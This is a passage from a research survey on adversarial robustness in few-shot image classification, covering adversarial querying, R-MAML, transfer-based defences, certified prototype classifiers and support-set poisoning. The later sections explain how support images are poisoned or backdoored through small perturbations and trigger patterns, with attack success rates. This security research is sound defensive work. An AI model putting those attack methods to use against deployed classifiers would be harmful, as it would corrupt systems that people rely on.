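Adversarial querying is the special case in which γ_in is zero and only R remains in the outer loop. Wang and colleagues trained one version with attacks in both loops and another with attacks in the outer loop alone, using 1-shot miniImageNet tasks and a budget of 2/255. The two had nearly the same robust accuracy on 2,400 test tasks at budgets up to 10/255.

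Perturbing the support images at meta-testing raised robust accuracy only from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%. Wang and colleagues also generated images that strongly activate a single neuron. These images showed the outlines and colours of objects in both robust versions of MAML, but not in plain MAML. Images from a randomly chosen neuron are weak evidence of what a network has learned, but the accuracy figures agree with those of Goldblum and colleagues. Attacks in the outer loop are enough when the support images are clean.

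### Adapting only the last layer

Goldblum and colleagues restricted MAML's adaptation to the last layer, during both meta-training and meta-testing, and combined this with adversarial querying. On 5-shot miniImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 23.07% to 25.15% and clean accuracy from 33.45% to 40.06%.

Their explanation draws on earlier work in transfer learning, which found that robustness lies mainly in a network's early layers and that retraining those layers damages it. A few gradient steps on clean photographs do not train the network to preserve what it learned from perturbed ones, but freezing the backbone removes the problem.

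Some theory supports this arrangement. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* assumes that all tasks share one representation and that each needs only a linear predictor on top. Its bounds on the error under attack for a new task show that adversarial training on diverse earlier tasks helps protect a task with little data. MAML may also lose little from the restriction, since its early layers change only slightly during adaptation anyway, according to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

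Wang and colleagues did not see the gains that Goldblum and colleagues saw. When they restricted R-MAML's inner loop to the last layer, clean accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.46% and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 22.9% to 22.7%. Their tasks had one example per class, their budget was a quarter as large, and their training kept a loss on clean queries, so any of these could explain the different result. The restriction cut training time from 54 minutes per epoch to 36.

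### Trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy

Adversarial querying trains on perturbed queries alone and offers no way to choose the balance. The TRADES form of adversarial training does offer one. It adds two terms, a loss on the clean image and a penalty when the prediction for the perturbed copy drifts away from the prediction for the clean one:

L(x, y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

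KL is a measure of how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and a larger 1/λ puts more weight on keeping predictions stable. Goldblum and colleagues used this loss in the query step, called the result meta-TRADES, and tested it with R2-D2 on 5-shot tasks:

| Training loss | Clean, miniImageNet | Robust, miniImageNet | Clean, CIFAR-FS | Robust, CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 57.87% | 31.52% | 69.25% | 44.80% |
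| Meta-TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 56.02% | 30.96% | 66.29% | 45.59% |
| Meta-TRADES, 1/λ = 3 | 51.51% | 32.30% | 61.41% | 46.54% |
| Meta-TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 34.29% | 22.04% | 58.32% | 45.89% |

At its best setting, meta-TRADES lost much more clean accuracy than it gained in robust accuracy. On miniImageNet, it gained 0.78 points of robust accuracy and lost 6.36 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-FS, it gained 1.74 points and lost 7.84. Raising 1/λ from 3 to 6 made both scores worse on both datasets.

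The collapse on miniImageNet at 1/λ = 6 may be a mistake, however. The scores of 34.29% and 22.04% are almost identical to the 1-shot scores at the same setting, 34.27% and 22.00%, so someone may have run the wrong test or copied the wrong results. The milder decline on CIFAR-FS is better evidence that pushing harder for stable predictions eventually stops helping.

Most of R-MAML's apparent advantage in clean accuracy came from training with less weight on robustness. In Wang and colleagues' 1-shot tests, it had 40.9% clean and 22.9% robust accuracy, compared with 29.6% and 24.9% for adversarial querying. But they had set γ_out to 0.2, which gives the clean loss five times the weight of the adversarial loss. Duan and colleagues found that with equal weights, R-MAML is about as accurate on clean images as ADML.

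Duan and colleagues then looked for the reason clean accuracy falls. They counted the independent directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in a model's features for clean images. The robust version of MAML needed fewer directions than plain MAML, which makes new classes harder to tell apart. With one support image per class in training, the count was 80 for plain MAML and 22 for the robust version. With five, it was 157 and 71.

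Both counts rise with the number of support images, so the proposed remedy is to use more examples per class in meta-training than the model will get at test time. For 1-shot tests at an attack budget of 2, training with six examples per class gave 43.82% clean and 26.71% robust accuracy, compared with 37.16% and 27.87% for R-MAML and 45.00% and 0.60% for undefended MAML. The change therefore recovered most of the clean accuracy that R-MAML lost, while robust accuracy fell by about one point. For 5-shot tests, it raised clean accuracy by only 1.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points. The count of directions is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not separate its effect from other benefits of a larger support set.

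Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term Cross Adversarial Training*, also criticize adversarial querying for its training time and its loss of clean accuracy. One-step attacks can help with training time, despite ADML's history. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD in training with FGSM from a random starting point, and tested with 10-step PGD. An epoch took 44 minutes instead of 54, two more than undefended MAML, and neither clean nor robust accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. Dong and colleagues similarly cut R-MAML's total training time from 15.6 hours to 4.8, while its 5-shot accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 36.12% to 34.53%.

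### Robustness in unseen domains

All these tests draw their new classes from the same collection as the training classes. Someone working with scans or satellite pictures needs robustness that carries over to a different kind of image. *Few-shot Transferable Robust Representation Learning via Bilevel Attacks* (Kim, Ha and Hwang, 2022) presents a method designed for this that needs no class labels in meta-training.

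The method starts with two altered views of each photograph. In the inner loop, the model takes gradient steps on the two sets of views. An attack then perturbs each view to make it harder for the model to identify which photograph it came from. In the outer loop, the model learns to produce matching features for the two perturbed views of the same photograph. Because the training signal is the identity of each photograph, the features are less likely to specialise in the 64 training classes.

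Wang and colleagues had already found that a similar matching loss helped R-MAML. With it, R-MAML reached 38.60% clean and 26.81% robust accuracy on 1-shot miniImageNet, both higher than adversarial querying achieved.

The revised version of the bilevel work, *Learning Transferable Adversarial Robust Representations via Multi-view Consistency* (2022), reports robust accuracy more than 10% higher in unseen domains than earlier adversarial meta-learners achieved. Dong and colleagues' later comparison supports this. They trained on one dataset and tested 5-shot tasks on another, at 8/255:

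| Trained on → tested on | Adversarial querying, clean | Adversarial querying, AutoAttack | Bilevel attacks, clean | Bilevel attacks, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet → CIFAR-FS | 61.05% | 30.97% | 62.44% | 43.75% |
| miniImageNet → FC100 | 47.66% | 19.45% | 45.51% | 31.56% |
| CIFAR-FS → miniImageNet | 56.90% | 14.20% | 52.46% | 26.92% |

Robust accuracy rises by 12 to 13 points each time. With bilevel attacks, a model trained on miniImageNet had higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-FS than the 41.56% of a model trained on CIFAR-FS with adversarial querying.

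These domains are fairly similar, though. All three datasets contain small photographs of everyday things (FC100, like CIFAR-FS, comes from CIFAR-100) and differ mainly in resolution and classes, so the results provide little evidence about medical scans.

### Later methods

Dong and colleagues also re-tested the older methods without a change of dataset, using a common 12-layer backbone and AutoAttack at 8/255. On 5-shot miniImageNet, R-MAML had 36.12% robust accuracy, compared with 25.72% for adversarial querying. On CIFAR-FS, adversarial querying did better, with 41.56% compared with 27.77% for R-MAML.

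Both did worse than Li and colleagues' defence, which trains the model to give clean and perturbed images similar distributions of features and predictions within each task. That defence scored 46.50% and 50.64%. Dong and colleagues' method, which combines an episodic learner with an ordinary classifier, reached 50.52% on miniImageNet and 58.76% on CIFAR-FS, with clean accuracy of 68.79% and 74.83%.

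Other work carries adversarial querying over to large pre-trained models. Yang, Liu and Wei (2024), in *Mixture of Adversarial LoRAs*, start from a vision transformer, an image model that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They split each weight matrix W into two parts:

W = W_res + AB

The product AB holds the strongest components of the original matrix, and W_res holds the rest. Training freezes W_res and adjusts only the small matrices A and B, using episodes with perturbed queries. Yang and colleagues train several such pairs, each at a different perturbation budget. For a new task, the method measures how tightly each class's support examples cluster under each pair and how well the classes separate. It then blends the best pairs into the model. On tasks from unfamiliar datasets, this improved accuracy under attack by up to 49.72% over earlier methods, and clean accuracy by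 up to 12.92%. These are the largest gains among many comparisons, so typical gains are smaller.

More recent methods apply few-shot learning to the attacks themselves. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses MAML to train a classifier of radio signals. Each training task combines one attack method with one substitute model, a stand-in network on which the attacker computes the perturbations. The classifier learns to adapt to an unfamiliar attack from a few examples of it. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks that change over time, with little data on each. Its loss balances the different attacks to keep learning stable, and the method beat earlier ones in both clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100. Such methods can adapt to attacks not foreseen in training, but the defender must first obtain examples of the new attack.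 Adversarial querying needs no such examples, but it protects only against perturbations like those it trained on.

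## Whether robust few-shot learning needs meta-learning

Few-shot learners can be robust to perturbed queries without meta-learning. Ordinary adversarial training on all 64 training classes at once can produce a backbone at least as robust as one trained on episodes, though combining the two kinds of training gave the highest scores in a 2024 comparison. The first direct test, in 2020, had favored meta-learning.

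### The case for meta-learning

Goldblum and colleagues took the backbones of their four learners and trained each as an ordinary 64-class classifier on images perturbed with seven-step PGD. They then fitted each learner's usual head to the clean support photographs of new tasks. Backbones and heads were the same as in adversarial querying, which perturbs the queries of training episodes, so the comparison isolates how the backbone learned. These are the 5-shot results on miniImageNet, under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

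| Learner | Robust, transfer | Robust, meta-learning | Clean, transfer | Clean, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-D2 | 25.33% | 31.52% | 39.13% | 57.87% |
| MetaOptNet | 22.45% | 28.08% | 50.23% | 60.71% |
| ProtoNet | 22.31% | 27.99% | 31.14% | 52.04% |
| MAML | 18.03% | 23.07% | 32.79% | 33.45% |

Meta-learning beat transfer learning by 5 to 6 points of robust accuracy here and by 4 to 11 points on CIFAR-FS. The gap widened under a stronger attack that restarted PGD from 20 random points. The transferred R2-D2's robust accuracy fell to 19.75%, no better than the 20% expected from guessing, while the meta-trained R2-D2 lost only about a point. With one example per class, ProtoNet scored slightly higher with transfer learning than with meta-learning (18.06% against 17.69%), but both scores are worse than guessing.

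However, Goldblum and colleagues may have compared meta-learning with a poorly trained transfer model. The transferred R2-D2 classified only 39.13% of unperturbed queries correctly, almost 19 percentage points less than the meta-trained version, which was also trained on perturbed images. The training settings came from earlier work, and Goldblum and colleagues did not search for better ones.

### Ordinary training with a calibrated head

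Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, went back to the transfer recipe and added two refinements. The first is weight averaging. Throughout adversarial training they keep a second copy of the backbone, which follows the first slowly:

θ_avg ← 0.999 θ_avg + 0.001 θ

New tasks use the averaged copy, which behaves somewhat like an ensemble of recent versions of the network.

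The second refinement is the head, a calibrated nearest-centroid classifier. For a support photograph with features z, it finds the two training classes whose average features, μ₁ and μ₂, lie closest to z, and takes the mean of all three:

μ = (z + μ₁ + μ₂) / 3

With five photographs per class, it averages the five results into one centroid. It then assigns each query to the class whose centroid points in the most similar direction. The backbone stays frozen and the support photographs are clean.

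A ferret photograph with odd lighting has a third of the influence it has in ProtoNet, provided the two nearest training classes stay the same. The average for each of those classes comes from 600 photographs, but using these averages pulls the estimate towards classes that are not ferrets.

Borrowing from the training classes can also give poor robustness. An older method, distribution calibration, uses them to generate many artificial feature vectors for each new class and fits a classifier to those vectors. On the same averaged backbone, it had 19.49% robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks, compared with 33.41% for the calibrated centroids. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that the classifier adapts too closely to clean features. The artificial vectors don't correspond to any images, so they can't be perturbed in training.

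They compared the method with their own implementation of adversarial querying on five deep backbones. The attack was again 20-step PGD at 8/255, on 5-shot miniImageNet:

| Backbone | Adversarial querying, clean | Adversarial querying, robust | Transfer with linear head, robust | Transfer with calibrated head, clean | Transfer with calibrated head, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.32% | 32.18% | 30.63% | 61.30% | 33.41% |
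| WideResNet-50-2 | 57.11% | 33.62% | 30.52% | 63.60% | 36.06% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41% | 33.62% | 32.29% | 70.13% | 35.40% |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.65% | 17.77% | 27.89% | 58.59% | 32.24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.97% | 16.69% | 27.11% | 60.92% | 33.87% |

### What accounts for the reversal

With a plain linear head, transfer still lost to adversarial querying on the ResNet and both WideResNets, if only by 1 to 3 points. The order that Goldblum and colleagues found therefore survives on three of the five backbones until the calibrated head comes in. For ResNet-18, Subramanya and Pirsiavash also measured each refinement separately:

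| Robust accuracy, 5-shot | Linear head | Calibrated head |
|---|---|---|
| Without weight averaging | 27.96% | 30.42% |
| With weight averaging | 30.63% | 33.41% |

Each refinement adds between 2 and 3 points, and transfer needs both to pass the 32.18% of adversarial querying. Neither refinement depends on training the backbone on episodes. A meta-learner could also average its weights and use the calibrated head, but adversarial querying was tested without either, so the result is only weak evidence against episodic training, though it is good evidence for the transfer recipe.

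On the two DenseNets, however, adversarial querying did worse than guessing. Subramanya and Pirsiavash found it hard to scale up meta-learning combined with PGD training, so this result probably reflects failed training runs more than a limit on what models can learn from episodes. That difficulty is still a practical reason to use the simpler method, though the simpler method did not save much computation overall. On WideResNet-28-10, it took 0.36 hours per epoch instead of 1.7 but needed 250 epochs instead of 60, so training took about 90 hours instead of 100.

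The calibrated head's lead over adversarial querying also varied with the dataset. With ResNet-18, it was 7.2 points on CUB (a collection of bird photographs), 4.9 on CIFAR-FS and only 0.9 on TieredImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset related to miniImageNet. This fits the way the head works, because a new bird species has close relatives among the training species, and their averages are useful stand-ins.

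The CIFAR-FS result depends on which version of adversarial querying is used as the baseline. Subramanya and Pirsiavash's version reached 34.24% robust accuracy, and their own method reached 39.13%. But in 2020 Goldblum and colleagues had reported 44.80% for R2-D2 with a smaller backbone under nominally the same attack, so the best published meta-learner was still ahead on that dataset.

The robust scores look sound on the tests Subramanya and Pirsiavash ran, which did not include AutoAttack. Running PGD for 200 steps instead of 20 changed the calibrated classifier's accuracy by less than a point, and very large perturbation budgets reduced it to zero, as expected.

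### Whether episodes overfit the training classes

In *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, published the same year, Dong, Wang and colleagues gave a reason to avoid training in episodes altogether. They argued that a model trained on many small tasks, all drawn from the same 64 classes, may overfit those classes and then lose its robustness on new ones.

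Their alternative starts from ordinary adversarial training on all the classes and classifies new tasks with ProtoNet's rule. It has three additions:

- **An auxiliary classifier** looks at an image's features and guesses whether the image was perturbed. This pushes the backbone to keep a record of the perturbation in the features.
- **Reweighting** makes training concentrate on the perturbed images that do the most harm. Half of an image's weight depends on how few attack steps it took to change the prediction, and half on how far the loss rose. An image that flips at the first of seven steps gets almost the whole of the first half, and one that holds out until the seventh gets almost none.
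- **A feature purifier**, a small network placed after the backbone, learns to map the features of a perturbed image back to those of the clean one. The test attacks include the purifier, so it does not merely hide the gradient.

With a ResNet-12 backbone, the full method of Dong, Wang and colleagues had 64.60% clean accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet and 50.71% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. In the same test, robust accuracy was 45.78% for R-MAML, the robust version of MAML, and 30.80% for adversarial querying. The PGD result overstated R-MAML's robustness. R-MAML's accuracy was slightly lower under one-step FGSM, at 44.75%, even though PGD is normally the stronger attack, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack later reduced R-MAML's accuracy to 36.12%, but lowered that of Dong, Wang and colleagues' method by only about three points, to 47.59%.

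The most telling number is the one without any additions. Plain adversarial training, transferred to new tasks, already reached 47.41%, so the three additions together contributed 3.3 points. (They mattered more with one example per class, where they raised robust accuracy from 29.13% to 35.18%.)

That baseline is hard to reconcile with the 27.96% that Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured for a very similar method. Both groups tested 5-shot miniImageNet with 20-step PGD at 8/255, and their scores for adversarial querying were close, at 32.18% and 30.80%. They used different backbones, heads and training schedules, but none of these obviously explains the 19-point gap between their baselines. The details of ordinary adversarial training evidently affect robustness more than the choice between it and meta-learning.

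As evidence for overfitting, Dong, Wang and colleagues cite tests on unfamiliar data. When they trained on miniImageNet and tested on 5-shot tasks from CIFAR-FS, adversarial querying had 37.33% robust accuracy and their method had 52.72%. When they swapped the datasets, the figures were 18.81% and 40.40%. But clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS was almost the same for the two methods, at 61.05% and 61.76%. If episodes had tied the features to the training classes, clean accuracy should have suffered too, so the failure seems more specific to robustness.

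Later results also make it doubtful that episodes are at fault. In a 2024 retest, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues measured the 2022 method on the same transfer to CIFAR-FS and found only 45.17% under PGD and 42.03% under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues' method, which uses bilevel attacks and meta-learns without class labels, reached 43.75%. It was also slightly ahead on FC100, but behind on transfer from CIFAR-FS to miniImageNet. A meta-learner can therefore carry its robustness to new data about as well as an ordinary classifier.

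### Combining the two kinds of training

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues then treated the two approaches as complementary. A similarity learner trains on episodes and compares queries with prototypes, as ProtoNet does. A class-concept learner trains as an ordinary classifier over all the training classes. In their analysis, the similarity learner tends to split a class into several clusters, some of which overlap with other classes, so a weak attack can push an image across a boundary. The class-concept learner separates whole classes more clearly, and only stronger attacks succeed.

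Their method, parameter co-distillation, trains both learners side by side on the same episodes, with the same network architecture. After every step it updates a third, unified set of weights:

θ_u ← 0.99 θ_u + 0.01 (½ θ_s + ½ θ_c)

Here θ_s and θ_c are the weights of the similarity and class-concept learners. During the last ten of 50 epochs, the method also copies θ_u back into both learners every ten steps. Otherwise, their weights could diverge so much that the average would be of little use. At test time, the method keeps only the unified backbone and fits a logistic-regression head to the support photographs.

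Two further techniques keep the learners similarly robust. First, attacks on both start from a shared perturbation for each class, chosen to disturb all the networks at once. Second, the more robust learner takes smaller training steps so that the other can catch up. For example, its step size drops by a third if an attack shifts the other learner's predictions twice as much as its own.

This work also contains the cleanest comparison of episodes with ordinary classification, because the same researchers trained both kinds of learner on the same backbones and tested them with AutoAttack. These are the 5-shot results on CIFAR-FS:

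| Training | Backbone | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (episodes) | ResNet-18 | 68.57% | 45.65% |
| Class concept (ordinary) | ResNet-18 | 66.15% | 48.81% |
| Similarity (episodes) | ResNet-34 | 72.44% | 49.85% |
| Class concept (ordinary) | ResNet-34 | 69.92% | 53.61% |
| Co-distillation of both | ResNet-12 | 74.83% | 58.76% |

Ordinary training gives 3 to 4 points more robust accuracy than meta-learning and about 2.5 points less clean accuracy. This is a modest trade-off, whereas each side had reported a clear win.

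The combination beats both, even with a smaller backbone. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues checked that the gain did not come simply from training two networks. Co-distilling two similarity learners gave 46.33% robust accuracy and two class-concept learners 51.17%, compared with 58.76% for the combination. Other ways of merging the learners also did worse. Averaging their predictions gave 51.73%, and joining their feature vectors end to end gave only 32.83%. On miniImageNet, the method took 16.9 hours to train, compared with 10.7 for the 2022 method, but using one-step attacks in training cut this to 5.3 hours and lowered robust accuracy by less than a point.

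### Prototype classifiers with bounded sensitivity

Adversarial training of either kind offers no guarantee, since a better attack might still succeed. A prototype classifier can offer one if its backbone has bounded sensitivity. Suppose that changing an image by a distance r never moves its features by more than L·r. Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz. Let g be the gap between a query's distance to the nearest wrong prototype and its distance to the right one. The change can bring the wrong prototype closer by at most L·r and move the right one away by at most L·r, so the gap shrinks by at most 2L·r. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

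r < g / (2L)

Suppose a ferret query lies g = 1.2 units further from the meerkat prototype than from the ferret prototype. If L = 1, no change to the input smaller than 0.6 can cause the query to be labelled a meerkat. If L = 10, that limit falls to 0.06. Scaling down all the features does not help, because g and L shrink by the same factor.

The distance r is the Euclidean length of the whole change, while the usual budget limits each pixel value separately. Changing all 21,168 values in an 84 × 84 colour image by 8/255 gives a length of 4.6. A radius of 0.6 covers a uniform change of only about 1/255 per value.

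*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, from 2026, applies this idea but does not test it on few-shot tasks. Its three datasets are handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. In each, the model is tested on the same classes it was trained on, with hundreds or thousands of training images per class. The method adds random noise to each training image and penalises the backbone if the features move more than L times as far as the pixels. It then freezes the backbone and learns one prototype per class.

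On digits, the resulting classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while models without the penalty fell to about zero. Results were weaker on Imagenette's colour photographs, where the penalty lowered the prototype classifier's clean accuracy from 76.40% to 67.19% and a support vector machine on the same backbone did better under PGD.

The training does not ensure that the bound holds. Random noise seldom points in the direction in which the features change fastest, and even among the sampled pairs the backbone exceeded the target L in 25% of cases on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10. A heavier penalty reduced violations on Imagenette from 98% to 13%, but clean accuracy fell from 76.36% to 30.69%. Few-shot use would add another difficulty, because a backbone that is stable around its training images may not be stable around images of unseen classes.

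Subramanya and Pirsiavash obtained a small guarantee for few-shot tasks by replacing PGD in training with interval bound propagation. This technique passes the full range of permitted pixel values through the network and calculates the range that each class score can take. A query counts as verified if the correct class scores highest whatever the attacker does within the budget. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS at 8/255, the calibrated head had 37.72% clean accuracy, 28.12% accuracy under PGD and 23.25% verified accuracy. The same head had 48.89% clean accuracy with PGD training, so switching to interval bound propagation lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Verified accuracy was only 3 points above the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

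## Corrupted labelled examples: poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who perturbs a query can spoil one prediction. An attacker who alters a labelled support example changes the model that learns from it, and so can affect every query that follows. Such an attack is realistic because people often collect support examples from places they cannot check, such as the web. (The labelled examples in a prompt are open to the same tampering.)

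### How far one example can move a class

A ProtoNet prototype averages five support examples, so an attacker who moves one example's features by 10 units moves the prototype by 2. In a class of 600 photographs, the same change would move the average by less than 0.02.

Suppose a ferret query lies 4 units from the ferret prototype and 5 from the meerkat prototype. If the ferret prototype moves 2 units directly away from the query, the distance grows to 6 and the answer changes to meerkat. Any ferret query with a margin of less than 2 is at risk, although one shift cannot move the prototype directly away from all of them.

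The altered example can keep its correct label, so someone checking the support set would see nothing wrong. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes an older attack called feature collision, which slightly changes a support image until its features resemble those of one chosen query. For example, if a meerkat photograph is changed to have nearly the same features as a particular ferret photograph, the adapted model is likely to call that ferret a meerkat.

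### Attacking through the adaptation step

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, attacked learners after meta-training. Their attacker changes some of the support images, within a budget ε, to make the adapted model useless on all queries. The attacker has full access to a surrogate model, which may be the victim's own, and enough labelled data to form a query set.

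With A(θ, S) again standing for the parameters after adaptation, the attacker solves

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(A(θ, S + δ); Q)

Each PGD step in adversarial support poisoning adapts the learner to the perturbed support images, measures its loss on the attacker's queries Q, and updates the support pixels using the gradient backpropagated through the adaptation. The attack optimises all the altered images together, so their effects can reinforce one another. A simpler "swap" attack perturbs queries in the ordinary way against the adapted model, then inserts them into the support set. It needs less compute because it does not backpropagate through the adaptation.

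The main target was Simple CNAPs, a relative of ProtoNet in which a second network adjusts the backbone to each task. The attacker altered a fifth of the support images by up to 5% of the pixel range, or about 13/255. These are the accuracies on queries that played no part in the attack:

| Dataset | Clean | Support poisoning | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
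| Birds | 71.4% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 27.7% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

Support poisoning did far more damage than the swap attack on every dataset. Digits were the most robust, much as Omniglot's characters were under query attacks.

The result changed when the victim had a different network from the surrogate. In one test on ImageNet, with a budget of 10% of the pixel range, the two attacks gave these accuracies:

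| Network | Clean | Support poisoning | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 54.1% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Same backbone, with task adjustment switched on | 58.1% | 46.2% | 41.1% |
| A separately trained backbone | 45.7% | 41.8% | 35.7% |

Support poisoning lost most of its effect when transferred to other networks, where the swap attack did more damage. Oddly, the swapped images reduced accuracy more on both of these networks than on the one used to create them. In a test on CIFAR-100 with half the support set altered, the two attacks lowered the separate backbone's accuracy by similar amounts, from 40.1% to 28.9% and 29.9%. That test allowed changes of up to 30% of the pixel range, which should be easy to see, so the poor transfer was not due to a small perturbation budget.

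Oldewage and colleagues had expected images designed to mislead the learning process to transfer better than images designed to mislead one finished classifier. They tried to improve transfer by relabelling the surrogate's support set with the victim's predictions, starting from a swap attack, varying the clean images during optimisation and randomly disabling parts of the surrogate. Relabelling helped, but it helped the swap attack almost as much. These changes, which they call "mitigation strategies", were meant to strengthen the attack, and the study tested no defence.

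Poor transfer gives some protection to systems with a private backbone. But many few-shot systems use public backbones such as CLIP or DINOv2, and an attacker can download the same weights.

### Detecting a poisoned class

*Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who replaces all five support images of one class. Holding out one image and checking whether the model can classify it from the other four fails to detect the attack, because the poisoned images resemble one another too closely. On miniImageNet, ProtoNet classified 67.9% of held-out images correctly when the support set was clean and 99.9% when PGD had altered it.

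Their detector looks for agreement that depends on the perturbation:

1. Split the five images at random into four support images and one query.
2. Record the model's class scores for the query.
3. Pass the four support images through a filter that should remove perturbations, and record the scores again.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, and flag the class if the total exceeds a threshold.

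Filtering should change clean photographs little. When the photographs are poisoned, it removes the perturbation from the four support images but leaves it in the query, so the support images no longer match the query. The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, trained to preserve both the pixels and the few-shot model's features.

Tan and colleagues measured the chance that a poisoned set scores higher than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. Across three learners and two datasets, this chance was at least 99.7% for PGD with a budget of 12/255 and between 94.2% and 99.9% for a second attack. Simple median filtering came close, at 89.9% or better. Adding random noise was unreliable, and in some settings nearly every clean set scored higher than the poisoned ones.

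Detection was weaker when the attacker altered only one of the five images, though this also does less damage than altering more. The random split makes the altered image the query one time in five, and the filter is then not applied to it. Averaging over all five splits should help. The method cannot work with one example per class, because a single image cannot be split.

A more serious gap is that none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows the filter could look for perturbations that survive it, and such adaptive attacks have broken many defences against perturbed queries.

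### Guarantees from trimmed distances

A defence can limit the effect of any alteration, even when attackers adapt to the defence. FCert, a method by Wang and colleagues, measures the distance from a query to each support example, discards the largest and smallest distances in each class, and averages the rest. It then assigns the query to the class with the smallest average.

Suppose a query's distances to the five ferrets are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. Discarding the smallest and largest leaves an average of 4.3. If an attacker replaces the nearest ferret with an image 1,000 units away, the distances become 4, 4, 5, 6 and 1,000. The plain average rises to 204, but the trimmed average rises only to 5, which is the highest it can go when one ferret is changed. The same reasoning gives the lowest possible average for each rival class. The prediction is guaranteed not to change if the highest possible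 ferret average is below the lowest possible average of every rival class, however the attacker divides the altered examples among the classes.

The guarantee has no perturbation budget, so the attacker may replace the chosen examples with anything. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, extended the idea to CLIP by adding the distance between each image and a text description of its class. The attacker cannot alter the text. Their method, LeFCert, trims the image-to-text distances too. The table gives certified accuracy on tasks with five classes and ten examples per class, which is the share of queries that the model classifies correctly and provably keeps correct:

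| Dataset | Method | No altered examples | 1 altered | 3 altered | 5 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| TieredImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| TieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| CUB (birds) | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB (birds) | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so a 2-point gap is a difference of one query. In a test with 100 queries per class, LeFCert still certified 90% on CIFAR-FS and 71% on TieredImageNet with four altered examples.

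The drop to zero at five altered examples in one class follows from the method, because trimming can remove at most four distances from each end of a list of ten.

Certifying each query separately is also too pessimistic, because it allows the attacker a different set of alterations for each query. In practice, the attacker has to use one poisoned support set against all queries. When Lai and colleagues accounted for this, the certified share on TieredImageNet rose from 71% to 85%.

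Another variant certifies 48% on TieredImageNet with seven altered examples, but only if the total change to each image has a Euclidean length of at most 0.1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of that size alters each value by about a fifteenth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The variant took about an hour for ten tasks, while the basic method took 5.5 seconds. The basic guarantee is the useful one, provided that most examples in each class are clean and the attacker cannot alter the backbone or the query.

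### Backdoors in the support set

Poisoning of the kind above aims to cause errors on ordinary queries. A backdoor causes a chosen error only when its trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph. Without the trigger, the model behaves almost normally, so its clean accuracy gives little warning. (Researchers also plant backdoors on purpose, as stand-ins for biases inherited from pre-training.)

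Few-shot learning appears hard to backdoor with established attacks. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, tested such attacks on 5-way 5-shot tasks and found that they either failed to install the trigger or badly damaged clean accuracy. Altering one image per class changes 20% of the support set, and a model with so little data tends to fit either the clean features or the trigger. A person checking the 25 images would also notice a wrong label or a repeated pattern.

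The attack that Liu and colleagues then designed avoids both problems. It uses a trigger whose features lie far from those of ordinary images, and links it to the target class through small perturbations of the support images, within 8/255. The labels stay correct, and the visible trigger appears only in the queries. These are the results on miniImageNet, where about 20% of triggered images would land in the target class by chance:

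| Learner | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, with backdoor | Triggered images put in target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer with a fine-tuned head | 71.4% | 65.5% | 89.1% |
| MAML | 65.2% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| ProtoNet | 69.9% | 61.6% | 60.1% |

ProtoNet was the least vulnerable, perhaps because it does no training on the support set, but older attacks had done no better than chance against it. Pre-training on more data did not help. With four CLIP image encoders, the attack succeeded between 82% and nearly 100% of the time.

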